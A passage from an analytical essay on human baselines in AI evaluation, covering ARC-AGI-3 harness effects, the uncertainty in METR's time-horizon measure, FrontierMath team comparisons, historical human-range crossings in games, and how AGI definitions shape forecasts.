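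The critics are right about the 100% figure, though. ARC Prize could answer them by scoring every human attempt, including the failures, with the formula used for machines and publishing the average. It has released move-by-move recordings of all 342 plays of the public games, so other researchers could do the same for those games.

The critics' remaining complaint is about the harness, the software around a model. At launch, ARC Prize gave every model the same short instructions and no tools. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that a harness built for these games would measure the intelligence of the people who built it. It reports that Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of tr87 with a harness from researchers at Duke University and 0% without one, but 0% on bp35 either way. In posts described in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Chollet also argued that a truly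 general AI shouldn't need special help with tasks that ordinary people can do without any.

This is a good argument against harnesses that contain strategies for the games, but a weaker one against general features such as memory, which people already have when they start playing.

### One model with two scores

Memory soon became the main point of dispute. Scores were still tiny in spring 2026, at 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 7.8%. In July, OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that two general settings would have made a large difference. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other summarises old material when the conversation becomes too long. The Decoder explains that the model lost its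 reasoning after every action in the official harness. ARC Prize replied that it used a standard approach, without any company's special settings, to keep the comparison between models fair.

By September, ARC Prize was reporting results under both conditions. The scores in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* come from the semi-private games, and each row shows the model's reasoning setting.

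| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

In the Standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. The two scores that newspapers quoted, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of effort. The choice of harness changes the score by 36 points at maximum effort and by 80 points at low effort.

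The Standard harness is better for comparing models with each other, since it treats them all the same. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because a human player remembers on the tenth move what she was thinking on the ninth without having to write it down. Neither of the two settings contains a strategy for the games, so Chollet's argument about special help doesn't apply to them. A machine that needs them does depend on software that its maker designed, but anyone using the machine for real work would depend on that software too.

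With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average it needed about half as many. This is impressive because players who failed a level don't affect its baseline. However the human results are averaged, the typical player can't score meaningfully above 99.9%, because a game score can't exceed 100%. The 62.7% is harder to interpret because it may be above or below the average tester's score, which the critic puts somewhere between 40% and 80%.

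ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but did not claim that Astra was a general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

In November 2026, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas*, an article on a Brazilian technology site, reported that a newer OpenAI model had reached 100%. That would be only a tenth of a point above Astra's best score, though the improvement would be much larger if the newer model reached 100% in the Standard harness. A news report is also weaker evidence than results from ARC Prize itself.

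*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), from the same month, describes an agent that completed 143 of the 183 levels in the public games (78%). On the median completed level, it took 23% fewer actions than the human baseline. It still scored only 59.4% under the formula, because the levels it missed were the last ones in their games, which carry the most weight, and because it took more actions than the baseline on about a third of the levels it completed. A second run with a different configuration scored 63.5%.

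ARC Prize doesn't accept scores on the public games as a measure of progress, since anyone can study the games in advance. To demonstrate the problem, it released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves.

### Teams of mathematicians

A panel can also consist of teams. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In a 2025 contest, Epoch AI gave eight teams of strong mathematics students and specialists four and a half hours and internet access to work on 23 of the problems. The average team solved about 19%. The combined score, counting every problem that at least one team solved, was about 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini solved about 22%, more than the average team but less than all the teams combined.

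If every team had had a 19% chance of solving each problem, independently of the other teams, about 81% of the problems would have been solved by at least one team. The actual figure was less than half that. The teams must have solved many of the same problems and all failed on others, so extra teams would have raised the combined score much less than those assumptions imply. Extra time might have helped more, since mathematicians often spend weeks on a hard problem.

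Machines have since improved enormously. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. Epoch AI added that tier after the contest, so the eight teams have no scores on it. But if the teams solved only a third of the easier problems between them, they would almost certainly have done far worse than Astra on Tier 4 in the same time. The contest doesn't show how well specialists would do with several months.

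### How far off can ten people be?

Suppose exactly half of all adults can solve a certain puzzle. If we give it to ten randomly chosen adults, exactly five will solve it only about a quarter of the time. About a third of the time, either at most three or at least seven will solve it, so our estimate of the share of adults who can solve it will be wrong by at least 20 points.

If two of ten testers solve a puzzle, the 95% confidence interval for the share of people who can solve it runs from about 3% to 56%. If five of ten do, it runs from 19% to 81%. ARC Prize's rule therefore shows that some people can do a task but gives little information about how many.

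An average over many tasks is more reliable if different people attempt each one. With 100 such puzzles and a new group of ten for each, the errors largely cancel and the standard error of the average is about 1.6 points. If the same ten people attempt all 100, the group may be unusually able, and adding puzzles won't correct for that. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the average will be at least 4.7 points. With so few people, the 95% interval extends about 11 points either way. A machine that beat the average of these ten by eight points might be no better than the average adult.

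The choice of tasks also adds uncertainty. The share of players who finished ranges from 14% to 100% across the public ARC-AGI-3 games. If we treat the 25 games as a sample of all the games ARC Prize might have made in the same style, the 45% average has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

Even a large sample of people can leave the average human score uncertain. *H-ARC* estimates that average human performance on the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks is between 55.9% and 68.9%. With hundreds of workers on these tasks, the standard error should be only about one point, so most of that 13-point range must come from something other than the number of people.

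The baselines for individual ARC-AGI-3 levels are probably the least certain of all these numbers. Only two people finished bp35, and under the median rule the baseline for its last level is the higher of their two action counts. If the slower player had been slightly luckier and needed fewer actions, every machine's score on the level would be lower. Squaring enlarges the error. A machine that takes 20 actions scores 25% against a baseline of 10, but 36% if the baseline happens to be 12 and 16% if it happens to be 8. Many of these errors will cancel out over hundreds of levels, but they may not within a single game, and the last levels, which have the most weight, tend to have the fewest people behind their baselines. More players would help. On lp85, 54 people played and 15 finished, so no single player's luck can move the baseline very far.

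## Human working time as a unit of measurement

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time as its unit, whereas ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions that people and machines need. METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, is the time skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) puts this horizon at two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, and about 110 minutes for o3, from 2025.

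An ordinary percentage score would tell us little about the difference between those two models, because most tests are either far too hard for GPT-2 or easy for o3. Hours are also a unit that people can understand without having seen the tasks, which probably helped make METR's chart of time horizons famous. Transformer's critical article *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the benchmark "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal".

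A horizon of 110 minutes means that o3 has even odds of completing a task that takes a person 110 minutes. This isn't how long o3 can work alone, since models are usually much faster than people when they solve a task.

### From a stopwatch to a curve

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. Five of them show the range:

| Task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
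| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program that converts data to another format, using examples to work out the rules | 56 minutes |
| Make a program for testing share trades run 30 times faster | 8 hours |

METR times skilled professionals on the tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and know the field, but have no inside knowledge of the particular project. METR uses the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the task's length. For 21 tasks it had no human time to use, so its researchers estimated one.

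Each model attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR bases the pass mark on human performance. For seven research tasks from a set called RE-Bench, for example, a model has to match the average score people reached in seven to nine hours.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

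- p is the probability that the model completes a task.
- t is the length of the task in human time.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon.
- β (beta) is how steeply the model's success falls as tasks get longer.

METR knows t and looks for the values of h and β that best fit the model's successes and failures. If t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is 50%. Take a model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 1. It has an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour task. (The formula resembles item response theory, except that a task's difficulty comes from the stopwatch instead of from who solved it.)

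This model's 80% time horizon is therefore 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. Even 80% is too low for many jobs. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limitations, one of the paper's main authors at METR wrote that some tasks are worth automating only if the machine succeeds at least 98% of the time. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks of each length, more than METR had for all lengths together.

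### Whose time, and which attempts

Suppose two people complete a task, one in an hour and the other in four hours. Their arithmetic mean is 2.5 hours and their geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, because the geometric mean gives slow runs less influence. According to METR's January note, using the arithmetic mean would have increased the average human times by a similar amount, about 25%. Neither mean is wrong, but someone paying for the work would want the arithmetic mean, because the slow runs cost money too.

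METR leaves out failed attempts, which probably matters more. On RE-Bench and HCAST, the set that supplied most of the longer tasks, people made 558 attempts and 286 succeeded. If one person finishes a task in two hours and two others give up after six, METR records a length of two hours. As with ARC-AGI-3's baselines, the people who found the task hardest have no effect on the result.

METR replies that testers often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's difficulty. That is a good reason not to treat every failure as proof that a task takes longer, but some of those testers must have been stuck. In an independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that accounting for the failures would make models' horizons 28% to 47% longer.

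Because of these failures, the testers' own 50% time horizon is only about 1.5 hours when we fit the same curve to their attempts as to a model's, although METR paid them for up to eight. Taken literally, this would mean that o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, was already better than the professionals who set its standard. METR considers the testers' figure too low, again because many failures had irrelevant causes. Someone who gives up on a six-hour task because the pay no longer seems worth it might well have finished it at work. We therefore shouldn't conclude that a model has overtaken skilled people as soon as its horizon passes 1.5 hours. A horizon of eight hours also doesn't mean that a model is only as reliable as a person with eight hours to spend, since that person may fail more than half the time.

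Whose time is measured can matter far more than which average is used. On a small set of real changes to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At those ratios, a repair that takes a maintainer 20 minutes would take a contractor between 100 minutes and six hours.

The models succeeded on these repairs as often as the contractors' times predicted, but less often than the maintainers' times predicted. A two-hour horizon in contractor time might therefore be only 7 to 24 minutes in maintainer time. Contractors seem the fairer comparison for testing general skill, because the model is also new to the code. But a company considering handing its maintainers' work to a model should use the maintainers' times. Otherwise it would count the time a newcomer spends learning the code as work the model saves.

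### How exact is a time horizon?

METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The January note's author said he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. A 10% difference between two models' horizons is therefore too small a basis for ranking them.

By March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon, at just under 12 hours. The set of tasks had grown to about 230. An analysis that METR published that month recalculated the horizon under other assumptions:

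| Assumption | Horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's usual method | 11 h 59 min |
| The model succeeds at every task under 15 minutes | about 9 h |
| All models share one value of β | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the correction | 5 h 20 min |

The 9-hour figure comes from the way METR fits its curve. The curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so when Opus 4.6 fails a few, the fitted curve becomes flatter and crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and the horizon shorter, even though a model that does better on short tasks should not get a shorter horizon. Giving all models the same β avoids much of this problem, and it was also the best of the methods at predicting results on tasks that METR had left out of the fit.

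The estimate based only on private tasks is shorter mainly because it excludes RE-Bench, whose tasks are public and on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate, so the shorter estimate mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

Errors in the human times are harder to deal with. METR estimates that 80% of individual testers' times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. The longest recorded times will tend to be overestimates, just as some of the experts who qualified GPQA questions will have been lucky. This makes the best models' horizons too long. METR thinks correcting for it would shorten Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, but can't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large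 as 60%.

Most of the alternatives give a figure lower than 12 hours, though counting failed human attempts would raise it. A range of about five to fifteen hours would describe Opus 4.6 more fairly than 11 hours and 59 minutes, but it still covers only some of the uncertainty.

### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

METR has called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it used in the spring of 2026. None of those tasks was longer than 30 hours, and few were close to that. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that length.

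The formula gives a model with a 16-hour horizon and a β of 1 a 35% chance of success on a 30-hour task, and a model with a 24-hour horizon and the same β a 44% chance. If METR has ten such tasks, the second model should complete about one more than the first. An error in one task's human time, or a fault in its automatic scoring, could therefore lengthen or shorten a horizon by hours. Even longer tasks would not widen the gap between the models' success rates, but they would give METR results from beyond the horizon it is trying to estimate.

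Models reached this limit in the first half of 2026. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critical essay from November 2026, Naam gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours on METR's chart. The models that Kwa and colleagues tested had 50% horizons four to six times as long as their 80% horizons. If the same was true of Claude Mythos Preview, its 50% horizon was between 16 and 24 hours.

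METR responded with longer tasks. On 20 November 2026 it published a major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), whose full title adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". According to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing a report in The Information, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is roughly 40 hours, well beyond what the old tasks could measure.

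The new tasks extend the scale, but human times remain uncertain. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes them as "estimated to take humans far longer" than the old ones. Measuring those times would mean paying several professionals for a week each, which is expensive, and many would give up. If most of the new lengths are estimates, "about a working week" should be read as anything from a couple of days to a few weeks.

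### The trend is firmer than any level

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, 95% confidence interval 166 to 240). They trust this trend more than any single model's horizon, because many errors affect all models in the same direction. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same.

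In an independent analysis, ErnestScribbler tried several ways of handling failed attempts, missing times and small numbers of testers, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. The horizons were much less stable, because a systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

It is less certain that progress has sped up. In January 2026 METR released a revised set of tasks, adding more long ones and removing some that had turned out to be flawed. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on that revision, reports growth of about ten times a year, compared with about three times a year before 2024. Ten times a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same doubling time Faisal gives for the November update.

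METR's January note mentions a concern from Tom Cunningham, a colleague of its author. Most of the longer tasks have no human baseline, so if researchers consistently overestimate or underestimate how long those tasks take people, METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

This casts more doubt on the acceleration than on the long-run trend. The tasks' lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or roughly 13 doublings. Suppose the times for the longest tasks are twice too long and the rest are right. One of the 13 doublings is then not real, and the doubling time should be about 7.6 months instead of 7. But growth of ten times in a year is only 3.3 doublings. If the whole error falls within that year, 2.3 doublings remain, and the doubling time should be 5.2 months instead of 3.6. Progress would still have been faster than before, but by much less.

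METR could instead be underestimating recent growth. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger testers, which could change the doubling time, and has asked METR for the data to check. Stronger testers finish sooner, so the hard tasks would look shorter than they are for the typical tester.

A third problem with comparing growth at different times is that tasks that take humans longer aren't always harder for machines. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a fixed relationship between human working time and difficulty for machines. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the machines. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.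 This could make progress look unusually fast in the years when models passed through that range. It can't explain rapid growth after o3, whose horizon was already well above 30 minutes.

Evidence that doesn't rely on METR's task lengths also suggests an acceleration, at least at one company. From August to October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company's own index of benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders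 can't examine it.

Good evidence supports a long-run doubling time of six or seven months, and growth has probably accelerated somewhat since then, but a doubling time of exactly 3.6 months is not well established.

### Are the tasks like real work?

The most important criticism of METR's measure is that its tasks are too tidy. A program can score them, nobody has to negotiate with a colleague, and everything the model needs is provided at the start. Real projects often have none of these advantages. METR's January note adds that AI companies train their models heavily on automatically scored tasks, so it is hard to build an automatically scored test that doesn't overstate the models' abilities at least slightly.

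Kwa and colleagues tested part of this objection. They rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as limited resources and conditions that change while the model works. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. They improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks, so messiness seems to lower the horizon without slowing its growth. But even METR's messiest tasks are cleaner than much real work, and Kwa and colleagues accept that progress could be slower on the full range of what software engineers do.

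Length in human time also predicts success poorly outside METR's own field. METR applied the same method to tasks that require a model to view and use a computer screen, and found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because the models saw poorly. The January note puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making real coffee at about two minutes. It also mentions that OpenAI found no correlation, on a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, between a model's chance of success and a job's price, which should reflect the hours the job takes. The note describes the reason as unclear.

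METR's November update included work that requires judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, but they are evidence against reading "a working week" as a week of any kind of work.

#### Results from inside AI companies

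Naam argues that data from real work have superseded METR's chart. He calculates that AI systems reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on the chart are 41 times the Google figure and 33 times the OpenAI figure.

Much of this gap may come from whose working time is measured. METR bases its task lengths on how long people new to the project take, while a company presumably estimates how long its own researchers would need. If the contractors' times from METR's experiment are a guide, that difference alone accounts for a factor of 5 to 18, which would reduce a 33-fold gap to a factor of between two and seven. The remaining gap is still large, and the tidiness of METR's tasks is a plausible explanation for it.

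Naam also claims that progress on real work is much slower than the chart suggests. The data in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) support him only in part. They give the estimated share of research tasks that the company's agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

We can fit METR's curve to these figures by treating each task as having the middle length for its row (about 2.8 or 5.7 hours, using geometric means). The 50% horizon is then about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. On this rough calculation, OpenAI's agents became much more likely to complete long tasks but hardly any more dependable on short ones. The 80% figures are less certain than the 50% figures because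 they concern tasks far shorter than any in the table.

The kind of task mattered at least as much as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a model's training, 35% at launching a training run and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. A research manager who knew only that a job would take three hours could not judge well whether to give it to an agent.

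## How the choice of baseline changes the conclusion

By 1957 a program could play chess about as well as a human beginner. In 2006 the program Rybka earned a higher rating than any person has ever had. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) therefore estimates that machines took about 49 years to get from the bottom of the human range to the top.

Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict the results of games. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% against them, counting a draw as half a win. Beginners are rated around 800, average players 1500 and professionals 2200, and the human record is 2882. If programs had improved steadily from 800 in 1957 to Rybka's 2902, they would have passed the average player around 1973 and the professionals around 1990. We could therefore say computers reached human level at chess in 1957,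 1973, 1990 or the year they passed the human record, depending on whether we compare them with beginners, average players, professionals or the best player ever rated.

### How wide the human range is

AI Impacts, a research project on AI progress, compiled similar histories for other tasks. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) covers Go, and *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) covers draughts, or checkers. The fourth history, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020), covers naming what a photograph shows.

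| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Naming photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

Some of the dates are uncertain. The early date for draughts rests largely on a television demonstration that reportedly impressed IBM's shareholders. The later one comes from a match in which the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew because of illness. But even if the dates are off by five or ten years, there are still several decades between them.

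The three-year figure for photographs is less reliable. AI Impacts set the beginner level by testing five people, who were its own researchers and a few friends. They scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. The network that passed this level in 2012 scored 84.7%, so it hadn't yet beaten the best of the five. The top level comes from one person who had studied the categories and made mistakes on 5.1% of 1,500 images. A network reached an error rate of 4.5% in 2015, but its lead of 0.6 points is about the same as the standard error of the human figure. Someone who had practised for years, as chess champions do, might have stayed ahead for longer.

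Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, thinks that the human range is narrow. In *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences, he argues that the brains of the "village idiot" and Einstein have the same parts and almost the same design, and that a chimpanzee couldn't tell the difference between the two. The philosopher Nick Bostrom concludes that AI would cross this range quickly. In a talk quoted in Future of Life Institute's *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are*, he expects AI to take many years of work to reach the level of a chimpanzee, and more to reach the village idiot, but to be beyond the physicist Ed Witten "a few moments later".

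AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* rejects the inference that AI will cross the range of human intelligence quickly because human brains are similar. Breaking one random part can make a machine much worse, but this doesn't mean that adding a random part would make it better. Human brains vary partly because each generation acquires new harmful mutations, so two brains of nearly the same design can perform very differently. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives the extreme example of a brain-dead person, whose brain often has much the same architecture as a healthy one. Nobody would conclude from this that an AI at the brain-dead person's level could easily reach the healthy person's level.

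The same reasoning limits what AI Impacts can conclude from differences between people. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the contestants scored nothing and someone scored 100. We would expect large differences whether or not it is easy to build a better mind, so they are weak evidence of how fast AI will improve. The differences may also come more from training than from underlying ability.

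Part of the disagreement is about units. The best sprinters are about twice as fast as mediocre runners over 100 metres, which is a small difference to a car designer but an enormous one to a running coach. Yudkowsky may be right that people have similar brain designs, even though machines took decades to get from the level of the weakest chess players to that of the strongest. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises a more basic assumption, that all kinds of intelligence fit on one line. If they don't, "the human range" has a definite width only for a particular task and measure.

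The histories are better evidence than brain anatomy for predicting how long machines will take, because they are about machines. But three of the four cover board games, and progress has since sped up. Models overtook PhD holders on GPQA's science questions during 2024, and ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from under 1% to more than 60% in about six months of 2026, even in the standard harness. Bostrom's "few moments" is still an exaggeration, but decades would now be a poor default guess for tasks that language models can attempt.

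### A period instead of a date

On the invented test from earlier, the average adult scores 55%, the average professional 75% and the best professional 95%. Suppose a machine starts at 50% and gains five points a year. It matches the average adult after one year, the average professional after five and the best professional after nine. During the eight years between the first and last of these, people using different baselines can disagree about whether the machine has reached human level and both be correct.

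If the machine gains 20 points a year instead, those eight years become two. The choice of reference group matters for less time when progress is faster, but it matters just as much during those two years.

The time between matching the average person and matching the best is longer still for general ability, because machines enter the human range at different times on different tasks. They could beat every human chess player before they could name objects in photographs as well as an amateur. If general human level means matching the average adult on most tasks, machines may reach it long before they match the best specialists on every task.

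In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to name several points along the way:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
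| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

"Levels of AGI" applies each level separately to narrow systems, which do one kind of task, and to general ones. A chess program can therefore be "superhuman" while the best general system is only "emerging", the rating the paper gave ChatGPT in 2023. "Skilled" means having the relevant skill at all, so the paper would compare a machine's English writing with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

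The scale makes it easier to see where people disagree. Someone who says that AI has reached human level may mean Competent, while someone who denies it may mean Virtuoso. But a general system is Competent if it reaches the 50th percentile on *most* cognitive tasks, so two people with different lists of tasks could give it different levels. The reference group also changes after the first level, from unskilled people to skilled ones. The step from Emerging to Competent may therefore be small for tasks almost everyone can do, such as recognising faces, and very large for surgery.

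### Forecasts of different things

Forecasts of AGI can be decades apart partly because the forecasters have different thresholds in mind. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good forecasting records. For the survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI had to be commercially available and meet two conditions:

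- It outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This resembles an Expert general system on the DeepMind scale, but it is stricter because it allows no exceptions among occupations. A system that outperformed nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants would have to wait for the last occupation on the list. (A footnote in the same publication describes the threshold as top human performance, which would be stricter again.)

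The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median forecast for when is 2050. This is easy to misread as even odds of AGI by 2050. With an 80% chance that it happens at all, the chance by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 50% = 40%. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 75% in 2065, so the overall chance would reach 50% around 2057. (This is only approximate, because medians from many people don't combine exactly.)

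Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from its users, has a much lower threshold for "weakly general AI". An early version of the question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, asked for a single system that could pass four tests:

- hold a conversation well enough to pass a certain kind of Turing test, in which judges try to tell machines from people
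- score 90% on sentences that require common sense to interpret
- score at the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam
- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

The question describes all four as easy for a typical college-educated person, although only about a quarter of students reach the 75th percentile. None of the four requires the system to do anyone's job.

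In July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was 2028. Later that year, Metaculus showed 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for a harder question about "general AI". The next table compares these later figures with the panel's.

| Forecasters | What they forecast | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Panel experts | AGI by the panel's definition, if before 2100 | 2050 |
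| Panel superforecasters | The same | 2047 |
| Panel experts | 80% success on software tasks that take people eight hours | 2030 |
| Panel superforecasters | The same | 2028 |
| Panel members of the public | The same | 2037 |
| Metaculus users | Weakly general AI | 2027 |
| Metaculus users | General AI | 2030 |

#### Definitions or forecasters?

The panel's experts expect AI to do the eight-hour software tasks 20 years before AGI arrives. The same people made both forecasts in the same few weeks, so most of this gap must come from the difference between the two targets. For the same target, the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts are only two or three years apart, but the public's forecast for the software tasks is nine years later than the superforecasters'.

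Experts also disagree among themselves. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute about half of the variation in the panel's expert forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

The 22-year gap between the panel's 2050 and Metaculus's 2028 is harder to split between causes, because different people answered different questions. The definitions could explain all of it, since a change of target moved the panel's experts by almost as much. But the forecasters probably differ too. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. It also reports a 2022 survey in which 33 superforecasters, using Metaculus's definition of AGI, gave a median estimate of only a 25% chance by 2048. The survey took place before ChatGPT, so their low estimate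 may reflect the date as well as who they were.

Even on one website, a forecast depends on its date. In March 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI was September 2032, according to Longterm Wiki. Over the following months, the predicted date became almost two years earlier, a shift of more than half the three-year gap between the forecasts for Metaculus's two questions.

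The definitions look like the larger cause of the 22-year gap, because the panel's superforecasters don't seem especially slow to expect progress. They forecast 2028 for the eight-hour software tasks, the same year Metaculus users gave for weakly general AI. This is only my best guess until researchers run a simple experiment, giving each definition to a random half of one panel.

A definition can also change a forecast without changing what the machine has to do. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that can do all tasks and 2116 for full automation of all occupations. It attributes the gap to "definitional choice alone". Occupations are made of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The 69-year gap therefore can't measure how much harder the second target is, and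 much of it is probably an effect of wording. People may imagine a few routine tasks when they read one question and a whole doctor or carpenter when they read the other. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that other publications have reported the earlier forecast, for tasks, far more widely.

FutureSearch reduces this problem by comparing researchers' forecasts under one overlapping definition, so differences between the forecasts better reflect differences between the researchers. The definition is that machines can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than humans. But it doesn't specify which humans, and the average bookkeeper is easier to outperform than the best one.

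### A person alone, with tools or with AI

The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) defined AGI as a system that could pass a demanding Turing test against a person in the top 5% who has access to experts. This is a much higher threshold than passing the test against the same person working alone. For practical decisions, we have to distinguish between a person alone, a person with existing tools, and a person with AI.

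Suppose a professional writes a report in ten hours without AI and in six hours with it. A company is considering a system that writes the report by itself, but someone must then spend four hours checking it. The system saves six hours compared with the professional working without AI, but only two if the professional already uses AI.

These savings are plausible. Bilalić (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, cites a 2023 study by Noy and Zhang in which ChatGPT cut the time college-educated professionals needed for tasks by 40% and improved the quality of their work by 18%. Today's systems are much better, so the savings may be larger now, though they may be smaller on jobs that AI does badly.

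AI can affect the human baseline even when nobody uses it during the test. AI Impacts suggests that the highest human chess rating would probably be lower if players hadn't been able to learn from chess programs. The Forecasting Research Institute defines professional performance as it was in 2025, because later improvements in AI could also improve the performance of the professionals it is compared with.

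#### Novices in a laboratory

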